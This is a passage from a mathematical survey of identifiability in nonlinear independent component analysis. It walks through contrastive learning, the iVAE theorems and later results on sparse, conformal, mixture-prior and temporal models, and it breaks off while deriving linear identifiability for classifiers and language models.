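Before these papers, Sprekeler, Zito and Wiskott (2014) used time in what is probably the first identifiability proof for general nonlinear mixing, according to Hyvärinen and colleagues. But that 2014 proof required each latent variable to have a different pattern of correlation over time, which is often unrealistic. Permutation-contrastive learning works even when the latent variables have identical distributions.

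### Generalised contrastive learning

Generalised contrastive learning, from the same 2018 paper, covers both kinds of time structure and any other auxiliary variable. The analyst makes two datasets. The first contains the true pairs $(x, u)$. The second contains pairs $(x, u^*)$, which the analyst creates by shuffling the values of $u$ among the observations. A network learns to tell the two apart using a score of the form

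$$r(x, u) = \sum_{i=1}^n \psi_i\big(g_i(x), u\big),$$

and $1/(1 + e^{-r})$ is its estimate of the probability that the pair is genuine. Each $\psi_i$ is a small network whose inputs are one component of the code and $u$. The score can therefore model how $u$ relates to each component separately, but not how it relates to combinations of components.

The ideal score is $\log p(x \mid u) - \log p(x)$, in which the determinant again cancels. Write $y = g(x)$ for the code and $z = v(y)$ for the function that links it to the latent variables. Then

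$$\sum_i \psi_i(y_i, u) = \sum_i q_i\big(v_i(y), u\big) - \log p\big(v(y)\big),$$

where the last term is the log-density of the latent variables over all values of $u$ together. Now take the mixed second derivative with respect to two different entries of the code, $y_j$ and $y_k$. Every term on the left depends on a single entry, so the left side becomes zero:

$$0 = \sum_{i=1}^n \left[ q_i''(z_i, u)\,\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial y_j}\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial y_k} + q_i'(z_i, u)\,\frac{\partial^2 v_i}{\partial y_j \partial y_k} \right] - c_{jk}(y).$$

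The primes denote derivatives with respect to $z_i$, and $c_{jk}$ does not depend on $u$. For one photograph and one pair of entries, this equation has $2n$ unknowns apart from $c_{jk}$: the $n$ products of first derivatives and the $n$ mixed second derivatives. Subtracting the equation for a baseline value $u_0$ removes $c_{jk}$. Showing that the $2n$ unknowns are all zero then requires $2n$ further values of $u$.

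This is where the variability condition comes from. Collect the coefficients in the vector

$$w(z, u) = \big(q_1', \dots, q_n', q_1'', \dots, q_n''\big).$$

For every $z$ there must be $2n + 1$ values $u_0, \dots, u_{2n}$ for which the $2n$ differences $w(z, u_l) - w(z, u_0)$ are linearly independent. The three latent variables behind the photographs would need seven values of $u$. If the condition holds, the products of first derivatives are all zero, so no latent variable depends on two entries of the code. Since $v$ is invertible, each latent variable depends on exactly one entry, and no two depend on the same entry. So the code is correct up to permutation and a componentwise function.

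The theorem also requires $g$ to be smooth and invertible, although Hyvärinen and colleagues did not enforce invertibility in their simulations. In *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, Lyu and Fu (2022) point out that the argument relies on unlimited data, since one can differentiate the equation only if it holds throughout a continuous region.

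The auxiliary variable must affect the latent variables in sufficiently varied ways. Suppose that $u$ changes only the variances of zero-mean Gaussians. Then $q_i' = -z_i/\sigma_i^2$ and $q_i'' = -1/\sigma_i^2$, so for a given $z_i$ the variance determines both. The vectors $w$ then span at most $n$ dimensions instead of the required $2n$, and the condition fails however many values $u$ takes. For such cases, Hyvärinen and colleagues prove only the weaker result known from time-contrastive learning, which leaves a linear indeterminacy.

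If the means change too, there are two free numbers per latent variable, and the condition can hold. (The paper remarks that Gaussians with changing mean and variance are also too simple, but that remark does not follow from the condition it states, and the iVAE theorems cover this case.)

### The iVAE model

The contrastive theorems assume that there is no noise and that there are as many latent variables as measurements. The trained network also cannot generate new data. Khemakhem and colleagues removed these limitations by building the same assumption into a VAE. In the iVAE, the observation is $x = f(z) + \varepsilon$ as before, with at least as many measurements as latent variables, and the prior is

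$$p(z \mid u) = \prod_{i=1}^n \frac{Q_i(z_i)}{Z_i(u)} \exp\Big[\sum_{j=1}^k T_{ij}(z_i)\,\lambda_{ij}(u)\Big].$$

This is a product of exponential families, one for each latent variable. The functions $T_{i1}, \dots, T_{ik}$ are the sufficient statistics, and the numbers $\lambda_{ij}(u)$ are their weights. The weights and the normalising constants $Z_i(u)$ depend on $u$, but the sufficient statistics and the factor $Q_i$ do not. The user chooses $k$ in advance.

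The Gaussian is the usual choice. Expanding its log-density gives

$$-\frac{(z-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{\mu}{\sigma^2}\,z \;-\; \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,z^2 \;+\; \text{a constant}.$$

A Gaussian whose mean and variance both depend on $u$ has $k = 2$ statistics, $z$ and $z^2$, with weights $\mu/\sigma^2$ and $-1/(2\sigma^2)$. In practice, a small network or a look-up table maps $u$ to the mean and variance of each latent variable.

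Training maximises the same lower bound as in an ordinary VAE, with $p_\theta(z \mid u)$ as the prior and an encoder $q_\phi(z \mid x, u)$ that also receives $u$.

Without noise, maximising the likelihood of this model amounts to making the latent variables as independent as possible given $u$. The Darmois construction shows that independence alone does not identify the latent variables of a nonlinear model. Here, however, a single network must produce independent components at every value of $u$, whereas the construction would in general need a different function for each value.

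### Theorem 1 and its proof

Suppose two models give the same distribution of $x$ for every $u$. The first has mixing function $f$, statistics $T$ and weights $\lambda$, and the second has $\hat f$, $\hat T$ and $\hat\lambda$. Theorem 1 has four assumptions about the first model.

1. The characteristic function of the noise, which is the Fourier transform of its density, is zero at most on a set of measure zero.
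2. The mixing function $f$ is injective.
3. The statistics are differentiable almost everywhere, and the $k$ statistics of each latent variable are linearly independent on every set of positive measure.
4. There are $nk + 1$ values $u_0, \dots, u_{nk}$ for which the matrix $L = \big(\lambda(u_1) - \lambda(u_0), \dots, \lambda(u_{nk}) - \lambda(u_0)\big)$ is invertible.

Each column of $L$ lists how much all $nk$ weights change between the baseline $u_0$ and one other value. The conclusion is that

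$$T(z) = A\,\hat T(\hat z) + c, \qquad z = f^{-1}(x), \quad \hat z = \hat f^{-1}(x),$$

for some invertible matrix $A$ and vector $c$, where $T(z)$ stacks all $nk$ statistics into one vector.

The proof first removes the noise. The density of $x$ is the density of the noiseless $f(z)$ convolved with the density of the noise. A Fourier transform turns the convolution into a product, so equality of the two models reads

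$$F(\omega)\,\varphi_\varepsilon(\omega) = \hat F(\omega)\,\varphi_\varepsilon(\omega),$$

where $F$ and $\hat F$ are the transforms of the noiseless densities and $\varphi_\varepsilon$ is the characteristic function of the noise. By the first assumption one can divide by $\varphi_\varepsilon$ almost everywhere, which shows that the noiseless distributions are equal too. For Gaussian noise this is always possible, since its characteristic function is never zero. The step also relies on both models having the same noise distribution, which the iVAE theory treats as given.

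Next come the log-densities of the noiseless observations. For every $x$ and $u$,

$$T(z)^\top \lambda(u) + a(x) - \log Z(u) \;=\; \hat T(\hat z)^\top \hat\lambda(u) + \hat a(x) - \log \hat Z(u).$$

The term $a(x)$ contains the factors $Q_i$ and the volume term from the change of variables, neither of which depends on $u$. Write down this equation for each of the $nk + 1$ values of $u$ and subtract the one for $u_0$ from the others. The terms $a(x)$ and $\hat a(x)$ disappear, and the remaining $nk$ equations form a linear system:

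$$L^\top T(z) = \hat L^\top \hat T(\hat z) + b .$$

The vector $b$ contains only normalising constants. Since $L$ is invertible, multiplying by the inverse of $L^\top$ gives the stated relation with $A = (L^\top)^{-1}\hat L^\top$.

It remains to show that $A$ is invertible. For $k = 1$, the derivative of $T(z)$ with respect to $z$ has rank $n$, so the derivative of $A\,\hat T(\hat z)$ must also have rank $n$. This requires the $n \times n$ matrix $A$ to have rank $n$, so $A$ is invertible. For larger $k$, Khemakhem and colleagues combine the derivatives at $k$ suitably chosen points to reach the same conclusion.

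### Counting values of the auxiliary variable

For five latent variables whose means and variances both change with $u$, $n = 5$ and $k = 2$. There are therefore $nk = 10$ weights, $L$ is a $10 \times 10$ matrix, and the theorem needs at least 11 values of $u$. A dataset with two experimental conditions has only two, however many observations each condition contains.

Eleven values may still not be enough, because the weights must also change in sufficiently different ways. A smaller case shows this. Let two zero-mean Gaussian latent variables have changing variances, so that $k = 1$ and three values of $u$ are needed. Suppose the variances are $(1, 1)$, $(2, 4)$ and $(3, 9)$. The weights are $-1/(2\sigma^2)$, and their changes from the first value give

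$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1/4 & 1/3 \\ 3/8 & 4/9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det L = -\tfrac{1}{72},$$

so the condition holds. If the variances change in step, as $(1, 1)$, $(2, 2)$ and $(3, 3)$, the two rows of $L$ are equal and the determinant is zero. The failure is real, because a Gaussian with equal variances is round at every value of $u$. The spiral map preserves all of these distributions, and further values of the same kind would not exclude it.

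Khemakhem and colleagues show that the condition holds with probability 1 if the weights vary randomly and independently. In real data, the weights may not vary this way. For example, a drug that always changes two cellular processes in proportion would make two rows of $L$ proportional.

An analyst can at least check this condition on the fitted model, because the theorem treats the two models symmetrically. If the fit is exact and the fitted priors satisfy the third and fourth assumptions, the fitted model can take the role of the first model. This check is still valid only if the true process has the form of an iVAE.

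### From a matrix to a permutation

Theorem 1 alone is not enough to read single components, because $A$ may mix the statistics of different latent variables. Theorems 2 and 3 rule out this mixing under slightly stronger assumptions.

Theorem 2 covers $k \ge 2$ and requires the statistics to be twice differentiable and $f$ to have all its mixed second derivatives. Each row of the relation in Theorem 1 has a statistic of one latent variable on its left side, say $T_{il}(z_i)$. Differentiate it with respect to two different latent variables, $z_s$ and $z_t$. The left side becomes zero. With $\hat z = h(z)$, the right side gives

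$$0 = \sum_{a=1}^n \sum_{b=1}^k A_{il,ab}\left[\hat T_{ab}''(\hat z_a)\,\frac{\partial h_a}{\partial z_s}\frac{\partial h_a}{\partial z_t} + \hat T_{ab}'(\hat z_a)\,\frac{\partial^2 h_a}{\partial z_s\,\partial z_t}\right].$$

As in generalised contrastive learning, there are $2n$ unknowns for each pair of variables. But there are now $nk$ equations, one for each row of $A$, and $nk$ is at least $2n$ exactly when $k \ge 2$. Khemakhem and colleagues show that the equations have rank $2n$ almost everywhere, so all the unknowns are zero. Each $\hat z_a$ therefore depends on only one latent variable. It must be the same one everywhere, because $h$ could switch variables only where its matrix of derivatives is singular.

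The matrix $A$ then has one nonzero block for each latent variable $z_i$, and that block links the $k$ statistics of $z_i$ to the $k$ statistics of a single component.

With $k = 1$ there are too few equations for this argument. Theorem 3 instead requires a statistic that is not monotonic, such as $z^2$, together with continuous partial derivatives of $f$. For two Gaussians with changing variances, the first row of the relation reads

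$$z_1^2 = A_{11}\,\hat z_1^2 + A_{12}\,\hat z_2^2 + c_1 .$$

Neither coefficient can be negative, because the right side would then fall below zero for large values. If both were positive, the right side would reach its minimum only at the point $\hat z = (0, 0)$. But the left side reaches its minimum wherever $z_1 = 0$, which is a line of latent values, and $h$ maps different points to different points. So one of the coefficients must be zero. The general proof compares dimensions in the same way. The left side reaches its minimum on a surface of dimension $n - 1$, and each nonzero coefficient on the right lowers the dimension of the set where the right side reaches its minimum by one, so only one coefficient can be nonzero.

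This theorem improves on time-contrastive learning because it removes the mixing without a separate linear ICA step and requires fewer values of $u$. For five latent variables with changing variances, it requires six values.

### Means that change alone

Theorem 3 does not apply to Gaussians whose means change while their variances stay at 1, because the statistic $z$ is monotonic. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that $A$ cannot be reduced to a permutation in this case.

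Let the prior be $\mathcal N(\mu(u), I)$ and let $R$ be any rotation. The rotated variables $Rz$ have the distribution $\mathcal N(R\mu(u), I)$, so they are still independent given $u$, with variance 1. The decoder $f \circ R^\top$ undoes the rotation, so the alternative model fits the data equally well at every value of $u$.

For instance, let the means be $(0, 0)$ by day, $(1, 0)$ by night and $(0, 1)$ at dusk. A 45-degree rotation moves them to $(0, 0)$, about $(0.71, 0.71)$ and about $(-0.71, 0.71)$. The network that computes the prior can output these means as easily as the original ones, and adding a hundred more times of day would not change that. The rotation was impossible at the start of this section only because the analyst knew in advance where the night distribution was centred.

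The changing means still rule out the spiral and every other nonlinear alternative, because with $T(z) = z$ in both models, Theorem 1 gives $z = A\hat z + c$. The rotation problem of factor analysis remains.

A difference in variances would exclude the 45-degree rotation. If the two variances at some value of $u$ are 4 and 1, the rotated variables have a covariance of 1.5 there, so they are no longer independent given $u$. At a single value of $u$, one could first rescale the variables until their distribution is round and then rotate. But if the ratio of the variances changes with $u$, no single rescaling makes the distribution round at every value of $u$.

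### When the componentwise function must be affine

Theorem 2 by itself allows each component to be a warped version of its latent variable. If the true and the fitted priors are both Gaussian with changing mean and variance, the warp disappears. The statistics are then $z$ and $z^2$ on both sides, and the block for one latent variable gives two equations:

$$z = b_{11}\hat z + b_{12}\hat z^2 + c_1, \qquad z^2 = b_{21}\hat z + b_{22}\hat z^2 + c_2 .$$

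Squaring the first equation produces the term $b_{12}^2\,\hat z^4$. The second equation contains no fourth power, so $b_{12} = 0$ and

$$z = b_{11}\hat z + c_1 .$$

The component is thus an affine function of the latent variable. Its zero point, unit and direction are arbitrary, but equal steps in the component correspond to equal steps in the latent variable. This holds only on the scale where the latent variable is Gaussian. For example, if the logarithm of the cup's distance is Gaussian given $u$, the component is affine in the logarithm, not in the distance.

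The cases compare as follows for five latent variables.

| What changes with $u$ | Statistics per latent variable ($k$) | Fewest values of $u$ | What the data leave undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means of Gaussians with variance 1 | 1 | 6 | Rotations, reflections and shifts |
| Variances of Gaussians with mean 0 | 1 | 6 | Order, sign and scale |
| Means and variances of Gaussians | 2 | 11 | Order, and an affine function of each latent variable |
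| Smooth densities of any form, under the variability condition | Not applicable | 11 | Order, and an invertible function of each latent variable |

The last row is the theorem for generalised contrastive learning. It assumes no particular family of distributions, but it recovers each latent variable only up to an invertible transformation, which may be nonlinear.

### Why an ordinary conditional VAE has no such guarantee

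Like an iVAE, a conditional VAE uses a label $u$, but its decoder usually receives both $z$ and $u$, and its prior is often $\mathcal N(0, I)$ for every label. Either choice is enough to lose the iVAE's identifiability guarantee.

If the prior does not depend on $u$, every entry of $L$ is zero. The decoder can compensate for any rotation, or for the spiral, as in a VAE without labels. Giving the label to the encoder does not help, because the encoder is not part of the model that generates the data.

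If the decoder receives $u$, it is in effect a separate mixing function $f_u$ for each label. The terms $a(x)$ in the proof then depend on $u$ and no longer cancel. A decoder that fits the data equally well may leave the latent space unchanged for day photographs and rotate it by 90 degrees for night photographs. One component would then encode the cup's distance in the day photographs and the lamp's brightness in the night photographs, and no measure of fit would reveal the change.

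A prior that varies with $u$ does not fix this. If the latent variables are Gaussian, one can standardize them using the mean and standard deviation for each label $u$, rotate them, and then undo the standardization. Their distribution given $u$ does not change, and the decoder for that label can undo the whole transformation.

So the iVAE requires that $u$ affect the observations only through the latent variables. This is an assumption about how the data are generated as well as a constraint on the network's architecture. It fails if the camera switches to a more sensitive, grainier mode at night, or, in gene data, if $u$ is the laboratory and each laboratory's instrument distorts the measurements differently. If the decoder leaves out $u$ despite such an effect, the model must either fit the data badly or represent the instrument as if it were a latent variable.

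### What training has to achieve

Theorems 1 to 3 concern models that match the data distribution exactly. A further theorem by Khemakhem and colleagues gives conditions under which training an iVAE finds such a model. If the family of encoder distributions contains the true posterior $p_\theta(z \mid x, u)$, the lower bound equals the log-likelihood at the best encoder, so training becomes maximum-likelihood estimation. With unlimited data, maximising the bound over both networks then recovers the true parameters up to the indeterminacy in Theorem 1, or up to the smaller indeterminacy in Theorems 2 and 3 where they apply.

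The requirement on the encoder is hard to meet. Most encoders output a Gaussian with uncorrelated entries, but with a curved decoder the true posterior is generally not Gaussian. When the noise is small, the posterior is often close to Gaussian, but its entries are uncorrelated only if changing different latent variables moves the observation in perpendicular directions. In the cup example, the optics don't ensure that the pixel changes from moving the cup are perpendicular to those from brightening the lamp.

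Khemakhem and colleagues used a Gaussian encoder with uncorrelated entries in their simulations and still recovered the latent variables well. The mismatch therefore does not always prevent good recovery, but the theorem does not explain their result. The theorem also assumes that training reaches the global maximum, which excludes outcomes such as posterior collapse, where the encoder's output does not depend on the observation.

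### The corrigendum on discrete data

The published version of the iVAE paper claimed that its theorems extend to discrete observations, such as black-or-white pixels. Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim in a corrigendum. Their discrete model computes a probability for each pixel from $f(z)$ and then draws the pixel at random. There are finitely many black-and-white pictures but a continuum of latent values, so the map from latent variables to observations can't be injective. The Fourier step also fails, because the randomness is not additive noise with the same distribution for every $z$.

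Khemakhem and colleagues suspected from simulations with 100 binary measurements and 10 latent variables that discrete data may still allow recovery, but they left the proof to future work. The missing proof matters for gene expression, which many experiments record as counts of molecules. If most of the counts are zeros and ones, treating them as a continuous signal with added noise is hard to defend, and Theorem 1 does not cover a model that treats them as counts.

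## Proofs that need no auxiliary variable

Many datasets have no useful label, or one with too few values. The proofs below need no label. They instead restrict the mixing function, fix the shape of the prior, or use dependence between neighbouring observations. The results on classifiers and language models at the end assume no latent variables and only compare trained networks with each other.

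### Sparse mixing functions

The Jacobian $J_f$ of the mixing function is its matrix of partial derivatives, with one row per measurement and one column per latent variable. Its support is the set of entries that are nonzero for at least some latent values, so it shows which measurements depend on which latent variables. In *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022) base a proof on a property of the support called structural sparsity. It requires that for every latent variable there is a set of measurements for which that variable is the only one they all depend on.

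Here are two possible patterns for three measurements and three latent variables, with a 1 for each dependence:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&1\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&1&0\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The left pattern satisfies the condition because the first and third measurements share only $z_1$, the first and second share only $z_2$, and the second and third share only $z_3$. The right pattern violates it because every measurement that depends on $z_2$ also depends on $z_1$. Replacing $z_2$ with $z_1 + z_2$ would leave the pattern unchanged, so sparsity gives no reason to prefer either variable.

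For the proof, suppose that a fitted model with mixing function $\hat f$ and code $\hat z$ matches the data. By the chain rule,

$$J_{\hat f}(\hat z) = J_f(z)\,T(z),$$

where $T$ contains the derivatives of the latent variables with respect to the components. Zheng and colleagues assume that dependences do not cancel. If $x_i$ depends on $z_j$, and $z_j$ depends on $\hat z_k$, then $x_i$ depends on $\hat z_k$ in the fitted model. Since $T$ is invertible, one can pair each latent variable with a different component on which it depends, so the fitted support contains a relabelled copy of the true one. The analyst must also search for the sparsest model that fits. If the fitted support has no more entries than the true one, the two must be equal after relabelling.

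Now suppose that $z_1$ also depended on the component paired with $z_3$. Every measurement that depends on $z_1$ would then depend on that component, and therefore on $z_3$. But in the left pattern, the first measurement depends on $z_1$ and not on $z_3$. So each latent variable depends on a single component, and the latent variables are identified up to a permutation and a componentwise function.

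Zheng and colleagues describe the assumption about cancellation as one that almost always holds, but identifiability depends on it more than this suggests. The Darmois construction, applied to data from the left pattern, gives a model with a triangular support like the one on the right. This model fits perfectly and has independent components. It is also as sparse as the truth, since both supports have six entries. Yet its first component is a function of $x_1$ and mixes $z_1$ with $z_2$. Only the assumption about cancellation excludes this model, and an analyst can't check it without knowing the true mixing function. Sparsity helps more when there are more latent variables. With ten latent variables and two per measurement, the true support has 20 entries, while a triangular one can have 55.

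Sparsity can also resolve the rotation problem of factor analysis, and Zheng and colleagues prove a separate theorem for this case. In the numerical example of that problem, $A$ has two nonzero entries and the rotated matrix $A'$ has four, so a search for the sparsest matrix returns $A$ whether the true matrix is $A$ or $A'$. Finding a sparse model that fits therefore doesn't show that the true mixing is sparse.

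The photographs of the cup violate structural sparsity because the lamp's brightness affects every lit pixel, so no set of pixels isolates the distance. Zheng and colleagues give another example of a violation, in which microphones are crowded together in a safari park and each picks up almost every animal. The condition is more plausible for genes if each process regulates only some of them. The 2022 theorem requires equal numbers of measurements and latent variables, but *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) extends the result to cases with more measurements than latent variables, such as gene data.

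### Dense mixing functions with diverse influences

A newer theorem requires neither zeros in the Jacobian nor independent latent variables. Nguyen and Fu (2025), in *Diverse Influence Component Analysis*, treat each row of $J_f$ as a point in $n$-dimensional space. The rows must all lie in a diamond-shaped region (a ball in a weighted $L_1$ norm) and spread out enough that their convex hull contains the largest ellipsoid that fits in the diamond. A second condition restricts where the hull and the ellipsoid may touch. Roughly, each latent variable must dominate at least two measurements, raising one and lowering the other. This requires at least $2n$ measurements, but every measurement may depend on every latent variable.

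The training method considers only networks that reconstruct the data exactly and keep the $L_1$ norm of each row of the Jacobian below a constant. Among these it chooses the one with the largest Jacobian volume, $\det(J_{\hat f}^\top J_{\hat f})$.

The simplest case shows why this works, although its Jacobian happens to be sparse. Let the rows of $J_f$ be $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and let the constant be 1. The rows of $J_{\hat f} = J_f T$ are then the two rows of $T$ and their negatives, so the absolute entries in each row of $T$ sum to at most 1. The determinant of $T$ is at most the product of its row lengths, neither of which can exceed 1. The volume is therefore largest when the rows are perpendicular and each has a single nonzero entry, either 1 or −1, which means that $T$ only swaps variables and flips signs. Nguyen and Fu apply the general version of this argument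 at each latent value and use continuity to show that the order is the same everywhere, which leaves only a permutation and a componentwise function undetermined.

In simulations by Nguyen and Fu with three latent variables, the learned components explained on average 90% of the variance of the true ones with 40 measurements, 71% with 10, and 64% with 5. With 5 measurements, fewer than $2n$, a plain autoencoder did about as well (61%). However, they chose the strength of the penalties using validation data with known latent variables, which someone with real data would not have.

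### Independent mechanism analysis

Each column of the Jacobian, $\partial f/\partial z_i$, is the direction in which the observation moves when $z_i$ changes. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* requires these directions to be perpendicular at every latent value. The motivation comes from causal inference. If nature chooses how each latent variable acts without regard to the others, then the directions resemble random vectors, and random vectors in a space of many dimensions are almost perpendicular. One can measure violations by

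$$c(z) = \sum_{i=1}^n \log\left\|\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}\right\| - \log|\det J_f(z)| .$$

The sum is the log-volume of a box whose sides have the lengths of the columns, and the second term is the log-volume of the slanted box that the columns span. The difference is zero exactly when the columns are perpendicular. Reordering the latent variables or warping each one separately doesn't change the difference.

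This condition rules out the Darmois construction. With two measurements, the first depends on $y_1$ alone, so the columns of the Darmois Jacobian are

$$\left(\frac{\partial x_1}{\partial y_1},\ \frac{\partial x_2}{\partial y_1}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \left(0,\ \frac{\partial x_2}{\partial y_2}\right).$$

They are perpendicular only if $\partial x_2/\partial y_1 = 0$, in which case $x_2$ depends on $y_2$ alone and the two measurements are independent. So $c$ is positive for the Darmois solution whenever the measurements are dependent.

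Perpendicular columns don't necessarily determine the latent variables. If the data follow a round Gaussian in the plane, the horizontal and vertical coordinates are independent and their directions are perpendicular, but the same is true of the distance from the origin and the angle. One can exclude such special data distributions, but other alternatives might remain. The 2021 paper rules out the transformation from the impossibility theorem (convert to Gaussians, rotate, convert back) only under the stronger assumption that the mixing function preserves angles.

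Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, prove that one can't continuously deform a mixing function with perpendicular columns into others that fit equally well and keep perpendicular columns, provided the deformation changes nothing near the edge of the latent space. This rules out gradual versions of the spiral, but not isolated alternatives elsewhere. They conjecture that typical cases are fully identifiable. According to *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026), it is still an open question whether perpendicular columns are enough on their own for identifiability. Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2023), in *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis*, extend the approach to more measurements than latent variables, but don't settle this question.

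Whether the condition is plausible depends on the data. Zheng and colleagues point out that engineers tune the loudspeakers in a cinema to one another, so their influences on the sound are not independent.

### Rigid function classes

A conformal map preserves angles, though not necessarily lengths. Its Jacobian is an orthogonal matrix times a scalar, $J_f(z) = \lambda(z)\,O(z)$, so its columns are perpendicular and equally long. Buchholz and colleagues prove that this stronger condition does identify independent latent variables, up to their order, their signs, a shift and a common scale. As in linear ICA, at most one of the variables may be Gaussian.

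The proof uses Liouville's theorem that, in three or more dimensions, the only conformal maps from a space to itself are combinations of shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform rescaling and inversion, which swaps the inside and outside of a sphere. If $f$ and $f'$ are both conformal, so is $h = f'^{-1}\circ f$, and $h$ must therefore be one of these combinations. Independence and non-Gaussianity then exclude inversions and all rotations except those that swap or flip axes. The argument works even when the observations have many more dimensions than the latent space, which allows far more conformal maps, because $h$ always goes from latent space to latent space. In two dimensions, where Liouville's theorem does not apply, Buchholz and colleagues give a separate proof for latent variables that lie in bounded intervals and have densities bounded above and away from zero.

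An earlier proof covers local isometries, the special case $\lambda = 1$, in which small steps in latent space produce equally long steps in the data. In this case $h$ can only be a rotation or reflection followed by a shift, so linear ICA can complete the identification. Nelson and colleagues also use linear ICA as the final step in a 2026 theorem for maps that are only nearly isometric.

A local isometry would require that moving the cup by one unit change the picture by the same amount wherever the cup stands, and that brightening the lamp by one unit change it by that amount too. Buchholz and colleagues relax this requirement by proving a version of the conformal result that allows each latent variable to be rescaled separately. The latent variables are then identified up to a componentwise function, meaning a separate function of each variable. But this version still requires the variables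 to change the picture in perpendicular directions, and the optics don't ensure that.

Requiring the mixing function to preserve volume, with $|\det J_f| = 1$ everywhere, is too weak to make the latents identifiable. The spiral map $m$ rotates each circle centered on the origin, so it preserves both area and the Gaussian prior. If $f$ preserves volume, then so does $f\circ m^{-1}$, and the two fit equally well. Buchholz and colleagues construct such alternatives for every sufficiently smooth latent density, even if the analyst knows that density. They compare conformal maps to solids and volume-preserving maps to incompressible fluids, which one can stir without changing their volume. In three dimensions, being conformal imposes five equations on the Jacobian at each point, while preserving volume imposes only one.

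### Mixture priors with piecewise-affine decoders

*Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) restricts both the prior and the decoder in a way that many existing networks already satisfy. It assumes that the latent variables follow a mixture of Gaussians and that the mixing function is piecewise affine. A network with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, is piecewise affine because it divides latent space into regions and is affine within each. The analyst does not need to know how many Gaussians there are or which one produced a given observation.

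The proof starts with a small region of the data in which both competing models are affine and invertible. An affine map turns a mixture of Gaussians into another mixture of Gaussians, so both models describe the data in this region by such a mixture, and the two densities agree there. A Gaussian mixture density is analytic, so its values in any small region determine it everywhere. The two mixtures are therefore the same, and an affine map links the two priors. If the mixing functions are also continuous and injective, the affine map links them too.

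An affine map can still mix the latent variables. Kivva and colleagues rule out this mixing if the latent variables are independent within each Gaussian and if, for some pair of Gaussians, the ratio of the two variances is different for every latent variable. For example, with variances $(1, 1)$ in one cluster and $(2, 4)$ in another, the ratios are 2 and 4. An affine map with matrix $M$ must then keep both covariance matrices diagonal, so $M$ must map the latent axes, which are the eigenvectors of the matrix of ratios, onto axes. The latent variables are therefore determined up to order, scale and shift. Two unlabelled clusters are enough for any number of latent variables, whereas the iVAE theorem needs more labelled values of $u$ as that number grows. However, the iVAE theorem doesn't require a piecewise-affine decoder.

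The paper uses a small example to show why injectivity matters. Suppose $f(z) = |z|$, and one prior has equal clusters at −2, −1 and 3 while another has equal clusters at −2, 1 and 3. If all the clusters have the same variance, both priors give the same distribution of $|z|$, although no affine map turns one prior into the other.

With a single Gaussian, the theorem covers an ordinary VAE with an injective ReLU decoder and leaves only rotations and reflections undetermined. The spiral is consistent with this because $f \circ m^{-1}$ is curved and therefore not piecewise affine. But a ReLU network with enough small pieces can approximate it arbitrarily closely. Such a network would almost match the data distribution while producing an entirely different code. The theorem excludes this network because the match isn't exact, but that is of little use to someone with a finite sample. The proof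 therefore guarantees less in practice because these models are flexible enough to approximate any distribution.

Kivva and colleagues distinguish the network that an analyst fits from the process that produced the data, and concede that the real process may not be piecewise affine. For example, an analyst can fit a piecewise affine decoder to photographs even if the camera's optics are not piecewise affine.

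### Dependence over time or space

The order of observations in a sequence contains information. Permutation-contrastive learning used this by treating the previous measurement as an auxiliary variable. Hälvä, Le Corff and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA*, instead build the dependence between measurements into the model. The latent variables are mutually independent processes over time or space, and the observations are $x_t = f(z_t) + \varepsilon_t$, with an injective $f$.

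Their first theorem removes the noise without knowing its distribution, which the iVAE theory assumes is known. The noise is independent across time and the signal is not, so any dependence between observations at different times must come from the signal. The theorem requires that the tails of the signal not be much heavier than a Gaussian's, that the signal at one time carry enough information about the signal at another, and that no direction of the signal contain an independent Gaussian part, since such a part could belong to either the signal or the noise. Under these conditions, the distribution of the noiseless data is determined up to a constant shift.

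The second theorem recovers the mixing function. Consider the joint log-density of the noiseless observations at two times, $t$ and $s$. It contains one volume term for each time. Differentiating once with respect to the code at $t$ and once with respect to the code at $s$ eliminates both volume terms, much as subtracting a baseline does in the iVAE proof. If $V$ is the matrix of derivatives of the latent variables with respect to the code, what remains is

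$$V(\hat z_t)^\top\, D\; V(\hat z_s) = \hat D .$$

Here $D$ and $\hat D$ are diagonal matrices that describe how strongly each latent variable and each component, respectively, depends on its own value at the other time. Without dependence over time, $D$ is zero and the equation does not constrain $V$. For a Gaussian process, $D$ is constant, and a fixed matrix $V$ that mixes the latent variables can satisfy the equation. But if $D$ varies with the latent values in a sufficiently non-Gaussian way, $V$ can have only one nonzero entry in each row, so the components match the latent variables up to a permutation and a componentwise function.

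The conditions can hold even for very simple processes. Suppose each latent variable switches at random between two hidden states, as a lamp might switch between steady and flickering, and the next state depends on the current one. The conditions then hold exactly when there is no interval on which the variable's densities in the two states are proportional.

Hälvä and colleagues believe that the condition Hyvärinen and Morioka used to prove their theorem on permutation-contrastive learning is slightly too weak, and replace it with a stronger one. They also say it is difficult to judge whether real latent processes are independent. If someone turns up the lamp whenever the cup moves away, distance and brightness are dependent, and the theorem doesn't apply.

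### Classifiers and next-token predictors

Classifiers and language models don't model how their inputs arise. They only predict a label or the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider networks that compute a code $g(x)$ with $d$ components, hold a vector $w_y$ for each label $y$, and predict

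$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(w_y^\top g(x)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(w_{y'}^\top g(x)\big)} .$$

This covers most image classifiers, as well as language models such as GPT-3, where $g(x)$ is the output of the last hidden layer.

Suppose that two networks with codes of the same length make identical predictions. Choose a baseline label 0. Dividing the probability of $y$ by that of the baseline cancels the sum in the denominator, and taking logarithms gives

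$$(w_y - w_0)^\top g(x) = (w'_y - w'_0)^\top g'(x).$$

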